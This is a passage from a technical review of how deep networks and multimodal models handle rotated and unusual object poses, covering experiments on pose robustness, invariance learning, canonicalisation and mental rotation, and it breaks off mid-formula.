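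In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested the effect of rotation separately from that of distance. They kept 17 objects at a fixed distance and turned each one about a single axis in steps of 2 degrees, on two natural backgrounds and a grey one. They then tested 38 networks on the resulting 27,540 pictures. On average, accuracy was 29.5 percentage points lower on rotated objects than on objects within 10 degrees of upright.

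ResNet-50 labelled 93 percent of the near-upright pictures correctly. No network's accuracy fell by more than 45.5 percentage points when the objects were rotated, so ResNet-50 must still have recognised at least about 47 percent of them. That is far better than Inception-v3's 3 percent, but the two tests used different objects, and Abbas and Deny had kept only those that ResNet-50 recognised easily when upright.

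Turning the objects about all three axes at once lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points. When Abbas and Deny also shrank the objects, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points lower than for ordinary views. The best network got only 75 percent of these pictures right.

For most networks, a simple rule predicted the effect of combining rotation and shrinking:

*P(correct when rotated and shrunk) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when shrunk)*

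If a network is right on 70 percent of rotated objects and 60 percent of shrunken ones, for example, the rule multiplies the two and predicts that it will be right on 42 percent of objects that are both. Abbas and Deny point out that networks would then be brittle whenever many changes occur together. With ten kinds of change and 90 percent accuracy on each, the rule predicts 35 percent accuracy on all ten together. With 99 percent accuracy on each, it predicts 90 percent. A network may therefore cope with combinations it hasn't seen, but only if it handles each change almost perfectly. Abbas and Deny tested the rule only on rotation and size, so it may not hold for other changes.

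### Training on the failed poses

Alcorn and colleagues also tried adding failed poses to the training set. For each of 30 objects, they added 1,300 pictures that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled to ImageNet, then trained AlexNet on the result. They tested it on new random poses of those objects and of seven held-out objects, each a different 3D model from a category already in the training set. The table gives the median share of poses that the network got wrong. Confident errors are wrong answers to which the network gave a probability of at least 70 percent.

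| Test objects | Errors, ordinary AlexNet | Errors, AlexNet trained on poses | Confident errors, ordinary AlexNet | Confident errors, AlexNet trained on poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| 7 held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The network learned to recognise 30 particular objects from almost any angle. Accuracy on the held-out objects rose from about 0.2 to 10.8 percent. Random guessing among the 30 new labels would give about 3 percent.

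This is weak evidence against pose training in general, because the experiment made it easy to learn shortcuts. There was only one 3D model per category, so the network could recognise it by its particular colours and markings. The grey background showed which pictures were renderings. The failed poses also had 30 labels of their own, so the network never had to learn that an overturned bus and an upright one belong together. (In the test, either label counted as correct.)

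Alcorn and colleagues acknowledge that the background and the small number of objects may have limited what the network learned. They suggest that many more 3D models might help, but no large public collection of sufficient quality existed at the time. AlexNet was also six years old by then, and after this training it classified only 56.5 percent of clean images correctly.

### Variety in the training views

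A network might not need to see every object from every angle if it can combine what it learns from different objects. For example, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, ask whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise the Thunderbird from the side.

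To find out, they rendered street scenes with five car models and divided the viewing angles into five ranges, which gave 25 combinations. They held out five combinations for testing, so that each car and each range of angles appeared once in the test set. They trained networks on a growing number of the other 20 combinations but kept the total at 3,400 pictures. A network trained on 10 combinations had about 340 pictures of each, while one trained on all 20 had about 170.

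The networks trained on more combinations had fewer pictures of each, yet they did substantially better on the held-out combinations. They did somewhat worse on new pictures of the combinations they had trained on. Madan and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with handwritten digits that varied in position or size.

Smaller gaps between the training views and the test views can't fully explain why training on more combinations helps. Madan and colleagues started with the views closest to the held-out ones and then added views that were farther and farther away, and accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose.

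The design of the network mattered too. Each system had to name both the car and the viewing angle. Two separate networks, one for each task, did much better on held-out combinations than a single network that shared its layers between the tasks. The shared network was equally good or slightly better on familiar combinations, so an ordinary test would not have shown the advantage of separate networks.

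Madan and colleagues looked for the reason in the networks' individual units, or neurons. A neuron is useful for recognising the Thunderbird from a new angle if it responds strongly to that car and about equally from every angle. They measured these two properties as follows:

*selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)*

*invariance = 1 − (highest response − lowest response)*

Here *a* is the neuron's average response to its preferred car and *b* is its average response to the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest and lowest responses are those to the preferred car across the viewing angles. If a neuron's average response is 0.9 to the Thunderbird and 0.1 to other cars, and its response to the Thunderbird varies between 0.8 and 1 with the angle, its selectivity and invariance are both 0.8.

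The combined score is the square root of selectivity times invariance. Like accuracy on held-out combinations, it rose as the training set included more combinations and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. This fits the idea that selective, invariant neurons help with new views, but it is only a correlation.

The test was also much easier than recognising an overturned bus. All the cars were upright, the angles covered only a quarter-turn, and the network had seen other cars in every range of angles.

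### What photographs leave out

Ordinary photographs offer much less variety than these experiments. *Every9D-22M* (Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski, 2026) mapped the directions from which cameras had viewed the objects in several datasets. In ImageNet3D, which has about 86,000 photographs labelled with the object's orientation, and in the older Pascal3D+, the views cluster sharply around the object's "equator", with few from high above or far below.

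Sommer and colleagues built a more balanced collection from 114,000 videos, most of them filmed by moving around an everyday object. It has 22.8 million frames in 630 categories and covers the possible directions almost evenly. They labelled the orientation of about 1,000 reference objects by hand, and a program aligned the other objects to these. People then checked each result from several sides. The labelling and checking took 199 hours.

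Sommer and colleagues trained a network on this collection to estimate an object's rotation, position and size. It generalised to other datasets better than networks trained on earlier collections. It also estimated rotation more accurately than previous general-purpose models on every benchmark except ImageNet3D, which Sommer and colleagues describe as biased in its viewpoints. Once its training included ImageNet3D pictures, it beat the earlier models there too. These results fit Madan and colleagues' finding that varied training helps with new views but can reduce accuracy on familiar ones. However, they are only indirect evidence about recognition, because estimating an object's pose is a different task from naming it.

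Even a dataset balanced across viewing directions might not include examples like the overturned bus. Viewing direction specifies which side of the object faces the camera, but not which way up the object appears in the picture, so an overturned bus photographed from the front counts as an ordinary front view.

### Larger networks and larger datasets

Training on many more photographs helps considerably, even if most of them show ordinary views. In Abbas and Deny's tests, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which had trained on about 300 million images, had the smallest drop in accuracy on rotated objects, at 14.5 points. Networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images had low accuracy on rotated objects, and those trained on an enlarged ImageNet of 14 million were in between. The type of network and training objective mattered much less.

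Performance depended on more than the number of training images. A smaller network trained by the same method on the same images did no better than many networks trained on far fewer. Three SWAG networks, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat the best Noisy Student network. Abbas and Deny suggest that augmentation may partly explain this difference. Noisy Student training randomly rotated and slanted the pictures, while SWAG training used only crops and flips.

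The Noisy Student networks were very robust when the whole picture was turned, but less robust when the object tipped towards or away from the camera. All 38 networks did worst when the object had tipped 90 degrees in this way. A program can turn a photograph of a bus by any angle, but it can't reveal the roof if the photograph shows only the side. Simple data augmentation of this kind therefore can't supply most of the missing views.

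The best network still made mistakes that people would probably avoid, such as calling a tank a shield and a cannon a harp. It also made more excusable mistakes, confusing a hammerhead shark with another kind of shark in poses that hid the shape of its head.

The weaker networks seem to have relied partly on the background as a shortcut. Most of them did better when the background stayed upright behind a rotated object than when the whole picture turned, and they did worse when Abbas and Deny replaced the background with plain grey. The strongest networks showed the opposite pattern, apparently because the mismatch between the object and the background misled them.

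Abbas and Deny gave CLIP, which matches images to captions, captions with words such as "upside-down" or "rotated". This slightly improved its accuracy on rotated objects but lowered it on upright ones.

The problem is smaller in ordinary videos of real objects. Abbas and Deny took 10,000 frames from videos that people filmed while walking around objects such as benches, toasters and bicycles. The networks' average accuracy was 5.2 points lower on these frames than on new ImageNet-style photographs of the same categories. Four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both, which suggests that such datasets cover everyday changes in viewpoint fairly well. The videos provide little evidence about the poses objects end up in after accidents, because people who walk around a bench rarely film it from below or turn it over.

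### People and models on the same pictures

None of these experiments measured human accuracy. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) therefore gave the same pictures to people and models. It used 147 pictures of objects from 51 ImageNet categories, rendered without a background, with 51 upright and 96 rotated. For each picture, the person or model chose between the correct label and one wrong label, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

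Half of the 24 participants first saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and the other half for 150. Half a second of flickering noise followed each picture. All the participants later saw the same pictures again with no time limit, and took about two seconds on average to answer. The models were five vision-only networks that had done well in Abbas and Deny's tests and seven models that combine vision and language.

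| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Average of five vision-only networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
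| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, but the vision-only networks lost more than 30 points of accuracy when objects were rotated. The same networks were nearly perfect on upright renderings, so the drop can't be due to the pictures being artificial.

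The choice of pictures may have put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues gave the Noisy Student network 180 random rotations of each object. They chose one rotation that it labelled correctly and one that it mislabelled, except for six objects on which it made no mistakes. The wrong label in each question also came from that network's guesses. They left the network out of the comparison, but similar networks are likely to make similar mistakes.

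The five vision-only networks did worse on rotations that Noisy Student had got wrong, averaging 54.2 percent, than on those it had labelled correctly, where they averaged 80.0 percent. Ollikka and colleagues estimate that Noisy Student fails on about 14.5 percent of random poses, but its failures made up 47 percent of the rotated pictures in the test. If we weight the two groups by how often they would occur among random poses, the networks' average rises from 67 to about 76 percent. Even after this rough correction, the networks trail people, who did about equally well on both groups, by more than 20 points.

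The two Gemini models scored within about two points of people, a difference of only one or two answers on a set of fewer than 100 rotated pictures. Other models also beat the vision-only networks, although Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse than chance.

Ollikka and colleagues can't say why Gemini did so well. Its training data may have included more pictures of rotated objects, or even pictures of these particular 3D models, which were available online. Language models can also use both labels while processing the picture, as people can, whereas the vision-only networks score their 1,000 fixed categories without being given the two options. Google has not published enough about the training to decide between these explanations.

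Rewording the question changed accuracy slightly. On the rotations that Noisy Student got wrong, it lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95 to 91 percent and raised GPT-4o's from 76 to 78 percent. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Why people need more time

People recognized rotated objects much more accurately when they had more time to look. At 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the vision-only networks. At 150 milliseconds, their accuracy was almost 19 points higher. Ollikka and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment in which Pierre Jolicoeur found that people took longer to name a drawing of an everyday object the farther it was turned from upright.

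Ollikka and colleagues consider several explanations. The brain may need time to gather enough evidence from a noisy signal. Later stages of the visual system may send information back to earlier ones, a process that the flickering noise would interrupt. People may also move their eyes to inspect different parts of the object, but this probably starts too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The experiment can't separate the first two explanations, and it doesn't show whether people imagine turning the object.

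The vision-only networks pass every picture through the same series of layers, so they can't spend longer on a difficult one. Ollikka and colleagues think that adding feedback might make networks more robust, but did not test this.

The networks were about as accurate as people who had only 40 milliseconds to look, but they tended to fail on the same pictures as one another and on different pictures from those people. Every vision-only network called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people got it right. The networks all recognised a jellyfish, perhaps from the pattern on its body, while people had more trouble telling it from a lampshade, which has a similar outline. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people, even at a glance, rely more on an object's overall structure, and the networks more on its details. They based this on looking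 through examples, and note that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately.

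## Whether a learned rotation carries over to new classes

Alcorn and colleagues' network learned 30 objects from almost any angle but still failed on most poses of seven held-out objects. Those objects also had new shapes, colours and markings, so rotation was not the only difficulty. A cleaner test trains a network on some classes at every angle and one class at only some angles, then checks whether the network recognises that class at the missing angles.

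A network that has learned what rotation does to any picture should recognize new classes when they are rotated, while one that has only learned what each class looks like at each angle has to rely on resemblance to its training pictures. This matters outside the laboratory because training data usually shows some classes from more angles than others. A child, for example, can turn a toy over to see every side, but sees heavy furniture from only a few angles.

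### The rotated digits

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, ran this test on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They made eight copies of each digit, rotated in steps of 45 degrees, then removed the upright copies of one class, such as the 5s, from the training set. The network saw 5s at the seven other angles and every other digit at all eight.

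The researchers trained a small convolutional network, a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron (a simple network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer). They repeated the test with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class.

All three networks were about as accurate on new pictures of the kinds they had trained on as on the training pictures, but much less accurate on the missing pose. Networks sometimes start to generalise long after they have fitted their training examples, so Perin and Deny also trained theirs for more than 1,000 passes through the data, but accuracy on the missing pose did not improve.

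Using more angles helped, and with enough of them the networks recognised the missing pose. But this doesn't show that they had learned rotation, because adding angles also makes the nearest training picture look much more like the missing one. The gap between the two poses is 45 degrees with eight angles and would be 10 degrees with 36.

The test is slightly unfair for 6s and 9s because the training set contains upside-down copies of both. A network trained without upright 6s may label them 9s because they look like upside-down 9s, and it may likewise label upright 9s as 6s if those are missing. This may explain part of the average drop, but not the failures on other digits.

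### Why a very wide network relies on resemblance

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of very wide networks, which have a huge number of units in each layer. As the width grows towards infinity, and with a standard scaling of the weights, training changes each weight so little that the network behaves like a much simpler kind of program, a kernel method. A kernel *k(x, x′)* is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The method's prediction for a new input *x* is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs *xᵢ*:

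*f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)*

Training sets the weights *αᵢ* so that *f* gives the correct label for every training example. The kernel depends only on the network's design and stays the same throughout training. If the kernel assigns a low similarity to an upright 5 and a sideways 5, training on rotated 3s and 7s will not raise it, however many there are.

Rotated data has a structure that makes the error easy to calculate. Suppose we make *N* rotated copies of one digit from class A, labelled +1, and *N* of one digit from class B, labelled −1. A full turn brings each digit back to where it started, so its copies form a closed loop. We then arrange all 2*N* pictures in a ring, alternating between A and B, and assume that the similarity of two pictures depends only on how many steps apart they are.

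The similarities between one picture and every picture in the ring, including itself, form a list of 2*N* numbers. We can write this list as a sum of waves. Let *λₖ* be the strength of the wave that completes *k* cycles around the ring. If we leave one picture out of training, the error on it is:

*ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩*

Here *λ_N* is the strength of the fastest wave, which changes sign at every step, as the labels do. The denominator, *⟨1/λ⟩*, is the average of 1/*λₖ* over all 2*N* waves. The prediction is the correct label multiplied by 1 − *ε*, so the predicted class is right when the error *ε* is below 1 and wrong when it is above 1.

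### An example with four points

Perin and Deny illustrate the formula with points on two circles of radius 1, set a distance Δ apart like the rims of a drum. Class A has *N* evenly spaced points on one circle and class B has *N* on the other, with each point midway between its neighbours on the opposite circle. The kernel is *exp(−L²d²)*, where *d* is the distance between two points and *L* controls how quickly similarity fades with distance.

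Let *N* = 2, Δ = 2 and *L²* = 0.25, and leave out one point of class A. Its squared distance to the other A point is 4, so their similarity is *e*⁻¹, or 0.368. Its squared distance to each B point is 6, which gives a similarity of 0.223. Its similarity to itself is 1. The list around the ring is therefore 1, 0.223, 0.368, 0.223, and the wave strengths are:

- *λ₀* = 1 + 2(0.223) + 0.368 = 1.814
- *λ₁* = *λ₃* = 1 − 0.368 = 0.632
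- *λ₂* = 1 − 2(0.223) + 0.368 = 0.922

The fastest wave is *λ₂*, and 1/*λ₂* is 1.085. The average of the four reciprocals is 1.200, so the error is 1.085 / 1.200 = 0.90. The prediction is about 0.10, just on the correct side of zero.

The table gives the results of the same calculation for other values of *N* and Δ. The correct prediction is always 1.

| Points per class | Distance between circles | Error | Prediction |
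|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.58 | −1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.29 | −5.29 |

Moving the classes apart makes the missing point easier to classify, because it then resembles its own class more than the other. When the classes are apart, adding points also helps, because the missing point then has closer neighbours of its own class. When both classes lie on the same circle, adding points makes the missing point harder to classify, because its nearest neighbours always have the wrong label.

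Class B's circle is complete in every row. A person who saw both sets of points might infer that class A also forms a circle and fill in the gap. The kernel method uses the B points only as examples of points outside class A.

### From circles to digits

Rotated digits don't form such a regular ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities of all pairs the same number of steps apart before applying the formula. They admit that nothing justifies the averaging in advance, but the errors the formula gave closely matched an exact calculation for pairs of digits and roughly matched the errors of trained perceptrons of ordinary width.

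For perceptrons, the fastest wave in the formula is stronger when the average of one digit's rotated copies differs more from the average of the other's. The denominator is larger when a digit's rotated copies lie close together. A perfectly round 0 is the extreme case, because rotating it changes nothing.

Perin and Deny then extended the calculation to all ten classes, with 13 handwritten examples of each. The predicted accuracy on the missing pose and the accuracy of a trained network both rose gradually with the number of angles. Neither showed the sudden jump we might expect if a network learned at some point that rotation leaves a digit's identity unchanged.

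Convolutional networks that end by averaging each filter's responses over the whole picture (global average pooling) can do better than this account suggests. An infinitely wide one made remarkably small errors on pairs of rotated digits, though nothing in its design ensures that it handles rotation. Perin and Deny suspect that rotated copies of a digit share small local patterns, such as short strokes, which the averaging brings out. The network failed on some pairs when its filters did not overlap. The result shows that, at least for simple pictures, the right design can make rotated copies look similar to a network without anyone building in rotation.

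### What the theory leaves out

The theory assumes infinite width and a fixed kernel. Real networks can learn features during training, which changes what they treat as similar. Perin and Deny cite Fort and colleagues (2020), who found that an ordinary network's kernel changes rapidly in the first few passes through the data and becomes better suited to the task. Perin and Deny's own tests suggest that feature learning made little difference on rotated digits, but they can't rule out that it would matter for photographs, other network designs or differently scaled weights.

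The theory also describes networks that start from random weights. A model that has trained on millions of varied photographs may start out representing rotated views of an object as similar, so the theory doesn't conflict with the near-human scores of the Gemini models on rotated objects. Some methods train directly on pairs of pictures of the same object before and after a rotation. Perin and Deny report that these methods carry rotations over to unseen classes to some extent.

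Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that their designers did not build in. This fairly summarizes their experiments, which used small networks trained from scratch on digits, but those experiments don't show that it holds for all conventional networks.

### Common classes and rare ones

A less extreme version of the problem is more common in practice. In most large datasets, a few classes have many examples and most have few. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar et al., 2022) tested whether networks apply what they learn about rotation from the common classes to the rare ones.

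Researchers used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They rotated each training picture once, by a random angle, and removed pictures until the largest class had 4,828 examples and the smallest had 5. They then measured how much a network's class probabilities changed when they rotated a new picture.

The networks were much less invariant on the rare classes. The same happened when Zhou and colleagues varied the background brightness or stroke thickness instead. Showing the rare classes more often during training helped, but a large gap remained, perhaps because repeating five pictures doesn't show them at any new angles.

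Rare classes also had fewer original characters, which might have explained the result. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave every class the same number of originals and varied only the number of rotated copies. The trend was the same, so a network's invariance for a class depended largely on how many transformed examples of that class it was trained on.

These results do not rule out some carry-over to new classes. Training on more combinations of car and angle helped in Madan and colleagues' tests, though the cars were upright and their views differed much less than an upright character differs from an upside-down one.

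Zhou and colleagues also tried to transfer the changes explicitly. They trained an image generator on the whole dataset without class labels, so that it learned the kinds of variation all classes share, and then used it to alter pictures from the rare classes. Combining this with the strongest existing training method raised average accuracy across classes from 77.3 to 81.4 percent on German traffic signs and from 76.7 to 78.8 percent on CIFAR-10. It gave no improvement on iNaturalist, a dataset with 8,142 species.

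The generator learned changes in lighting, colour and background. Zhou and colleagues did not try it on rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate pictures. An ordinary program can rotate the pictures of rare classes more easily, so the generator is more useful for changes that nobody knows how to program.

### Augmentation and genuine invariance

If we know that rotation is the problem, we can train the network on every class at every angle. Perin and Deny's problem then doesn't arise, because no pose is missing. But we still don't know whether the network has learned a general rule about rotation or a separate rule for each angle.

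Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, compared a network trained with augmentation to one that is invariant by design. They rotated MNIST digits by quarter-turns and left out the 9s to avoid confusion with the 6s. They made saliency maps for each network, which show the parts of a picture that most affect the answer. If a network uses the same features at every angle, its map should turn with the picture. The table gives the similarity of the maps after turning them back, where 1 means identical.

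| Training | Accuracy | Similarity of maps |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant by design | 94.6% | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 0.17 |
| Augmentation plus a penalty on changed outputs | 87.9% | 0.95 |

The augmented network was almost as accurate as the invariant one, but it seems to have learned separate features for each orientation. Moskalev and colleagues report that the augmented network's invariance quickly declined as the inputs became less like the training data. The experiment used small perceptrons, and saliency maps can be unreliable, so the size of the difference may not carry over to larger networks.

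The penalty made the maps much more consistent but reduced accuracy by about six points. Moskalev and colleagues traced the drop to a side effect. A network can change its output less when a picture turns by responding less to every change in the picture, including those that distinguish one digit from another.

Two mathematical results from 2024 seem to contradict the finding that learned invariance breaks down on unfamiliar inputs. Both concern ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks trained from different random weights, and show that full augmentation makes this average equivariant even for inputs unlike the training data. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel) proves this for infinitely wide networks, and *Ensembles Provably Learn Equivariance through Data Augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth) proves it for finite ones.

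These proofs pair each set of starting weights with an equally likely "twin" set that responds to an upright picture exactly as the first responds to the same picture turned by 90 degrees. If the training set contains every picture at every quarter-turn, turning the whole set leaves it unchanged, so training preserves the relationship between the twins. Averaging the trained networks' predictions over all starting weights therefore gives the same class probabilities for the upright picture and the turned one.

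This doesn't make each network invariant. Suppose one network gives "bus" a probability of 90 percent for an upright bus and 50 percent for a sideways one, while another gives 50 percent for the upright bus and 90 percent for the sideways one. Their average is 70 percent for both orientations. Moskalev and colleagues examined single networks, so their result is compatible with the proofs.

Perin and Deny's result is also compatible with these proofs, because they did not fully augment their training set. If upright 5s are missing, turning the whole training set by 90 degrees moves the gap to a different angle, so the argument about twins no longer works. Even where the proofs apply, they guarantee only that the average answer is consistent, and it can still be wrong at every angle.

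The type of network and the loss also matter. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) proves that augmentation and built-in invariance have the same best solutions in linear networks trained with squared error. It notes that this is generally not true for more complicated networks or other losses, though experiments suggest that nonlinear networks can learn invariance from augmentation if they have enough data.

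### Building the symmetry into the network

An invariant design avoids the problem of missing poses because it treats every class the same way. Perin and Deny demonstrated this with digits shifted sideways. When one position of one digit was missing from the training data, an infinitely wide convolutional network with global average pooling made no error on it, to within numerical precision. Their formula also gives zero error, because this network represents all shifted copies of a digit identically. Some of the wave strengths are therefore zero, which makes the denominator infinite.

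The guarantee depends on every layer. When Perin and Deny replaced the final averaging with a fully connected layer, the network no longer generalised well to the missing position, even though its earlier layers were still equivariant to shifts.

Common convolutional networks lose the guarantee in another way, as Azulay and Weiss showed in *Why Do Deep Convolutional Networks Generalize So Poorly to Small Image Transformations?* (2019). To save computation, many of these networks keep only some positions after a layer, such as every second one. Suppose a filter's responses along a row are 0, 5, 0, 0. Keeping the first and third leaves 0, 0. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 5, 0, and the network keeps 0, 5, so the feature appears in the output only after the shift.

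Rotation is harder to build into a network than shifts. Quarter-turns map a square grid of pixels onto itself, but a 30-degree turn doesn't, so the network can only be approximately equivariant to it. Designers also have to know the transformation in advance, and equivariant networks often need more memory and computation. Their biggest limitation, which simple data augmentation shares, is in handling three-dimensional turns that reveal hidden parts of an object.

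When designers know the symmetry, building it into a large network may still be worthwhile. Brehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared equivariant transformers, which have the symmetry built in, with ordinary ones on a simulation of colliding rigid objects. Ordinary transformers could match the data efficiency of equivariant ones if they trained on augmented data for long enough, but the equivariant ones did better at every computing budget tested. The advantage may be smaller for object recognition, because photographs follow these symmetries only loosely (buses, for example, are usually upright), whereas the laws of motion obey them exactly.

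### Turning the picture back

Another approach, called canonicalisation, changes the picture instead of the network. If a network recognises upright buses, a program can rotate a photograph until the bus looks upright and then pass it to the network to classify. This resembles mental rotation.

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng et al., 2025) introduced FoCAL, a method that needs no extra training. FoCAL makes several altered versions of a picture, scores how typical each one looks, and passes the most typical version to the classifier.

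The score can combine two parts. One comes from CLIP, which rates how well a picture matches the name of each category. FoCAL takes the average rating and subtracts half the highest one, so this part is low when one category stands out. The other part adds noise to the picture and measures how well Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can predict that noise, which it tends to do better for typical pictures. In one test, the CLIP part alone found the correct angle 68.9 percent of the time, and the two parts together found it 89.5 percent.

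The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, where FoCAL chose among eight angles using only CLIP's part of the score. The last column shows the accuracy the network would reach if FoCAL always chose the correct angle.

| Network | Upright, without FoCAL | Upright, with FoCAL | Rotated, without FoCAL | Rotated, with FoCAL | Rotated, angle known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
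| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

FoCAL recovered much of the accuracy lost to rotation, but it lowered accuracy on upright pictures because it sometimes turned them the wrong way. With the ResNet-50, accuracy rose 13.4 points on rotated pictures and fell 8.9 on upright ones, so FoCAL would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 40 percent of the pictures were randomly rotated. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22 percent. Checking first whether a picture is upright could avoid much of the loss, and in a preliminary test by Singhal and colleagues, such a check was 95 percent accurate.

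It isn't clear that FoCAL works better than augmentation. On rotated CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-50 with FoCAL reached 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 90.1 percent for one trained on rotated images, but the two networks were trained differently. In a small comparison using the same design, augmentation reached 72.0 percent, FoCAL 72.1 percent, and both together 73.2 percent. FoCAL's main advantage is that it works with an existing network and doesn't need rotated examples of each class.

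Singhal and colleagues also applied the method to three-dimensional viewpoints. The program TRELLIS builds a 3D model of the object from a single picture and renders it from 60 directions, and FoCAL picks the most typical view. On the hardest views of artificial objects, accuracy rose from 12 to about 62 percent. The test covered 14,789 of about 46,000 objects, partly because the researchers removed any object that the classifier recognised in fewer than 10 percent of its views.

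Singhal and colleagues then tested FoCAL on video frames of real objects, choosing frames in which the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 30 percent. Accuracy rose from 5.7 to 49.5 percent, but turning the same frames by a random angle raised it to 38.8 percent. Because the classifier did badly on the chosen frames to begin with, almost any change was likely to help. The difference of about 11 points between the two results is a fairer measure of FoCAL's contribution.

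The method is also far too slow for a moving car, taking about half a second per picture for ordinary rotations and 13 seconds for 3D viewpoints on the researchers' hardware. Someone must also choose which transformation to undo. Rotating a whole photograph of an overturned bus puts the bus upright but makes the road vertical. A 3D model makes it possible to turn only the bus, but the program that builds the model has to estimate what the hidden sides look like, which may be hardest for the unfamiliar objects that most need the method.

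## Mental rotation and new transformations in current models

FoCAL can turn a picture back to a familiar angle, but someone has to specify which transformation to undo. People seem able to imagine a rotation on their own, even with objects they have never seen. Multimodal models from late 2025 and early 2026 mostly failed at this when shown pictures of simple block shapes. But models have become very good at a related test, in which they must work out an unfamiliar rule for changing a coloured grid. The best scores on that test rose from 3 percent to over 90 percent in little more than a year.

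### The Shepard and Metzler task

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes. Participants had to decide whether the two drawings showed the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image.

Mental rotation takes more than recognition. Suppose we describe a shape made of cubes by listing the direction of each step from one end cube to the other. A five-cube shape might go right, right, up, back. If we rotate it a quarter-turn anticlockwise, as seen from above, right becomes back, back becomes left, and up stays the same. The table shows this shape and its mirror image after each quarter-turn.

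| Turn | Shape | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | right, right, up, back | left, left, up, back |
| 90° | back, back, up, left | front, front, up, left |
| 180° | left, left, up, front | right, right, up, front |
| 270° | front, front, up, right | back, back, up, right |

No description appears in both columns, so the shapes are different. But they have the same number of cubes, the same arm lengths and the same right-angled bends, so local features can't distinguish them. The shapes are also unfamiliar, so unlike a school bus, they have no typical colour or texture to help identify them.

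Shepard and Metzler's participants were highly accurate, and their average response time rose in a straight line with the angle between the two objects:

*time ≈ a + θ / v*

Here *a* is the time needed when the objects are already aligned, *θ* is the angle between them, and *v* is about 60 degrees per second. A 120-degree difference therefore added about two seconds. Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the picture plane.

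Many psychologists concluded that people gradually rotate an internal 3D model of the object. If people compared lists of features instead, there would be no obvious reason for the angle to matter. If they rotated a flat mental picture, rotations in depth should be harder than rotations in the picture plane.

More recent evidence suggests that the turning isn't always gradual. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes et al., 2026), participants could turn one of the objects with a thumbstick but couldn't see it while it moved. They made only 1.05 turns on average, of about 73 degrees each, and usually stopped once the objects were within 45 degrees of each other. They seem to have jumped to a roughly matching view and then compared the structures. The study had only 15 participants after exclusions, and turning an object by hand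 may differ from imagining the turn, although average response times were similar with and without the thumbstick.

### What image encoders retain

Most multimodal models contain an image encoder, a network that converts a picture into lists of numbers for the rest of the model to use. If the encoder discards the information that distinguishes an object from its mirror image, the rest of the model can't recover it.

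Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*. They tested four families of encoder, each in three sizes. One was a vision transformer trained to label pictures, and another was CLIP, trained on captioned pictures. The other two, DINOv2 and DINOv3, were trained without labels or captions to produce similar outputs for different crops and altered copies of the same picture.

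The tests used block shapes like Shepard and Metzler's, strings of letters or invented symbols, and realistic scenes of fruit on a table. Each test had 20,000 pairs of pictures, half showing the same thing from two angles and half with one view mirrored.

For every layer of every encoder, Mason and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that tries to answer the question from that layer's output alone. The encoder itself didn't change. If *z₁* and *z₂* are the lists of numbers for the two pictures, the probe computes:

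*P(same) = σ(h(|f(z₁) − f(z₂)|))*

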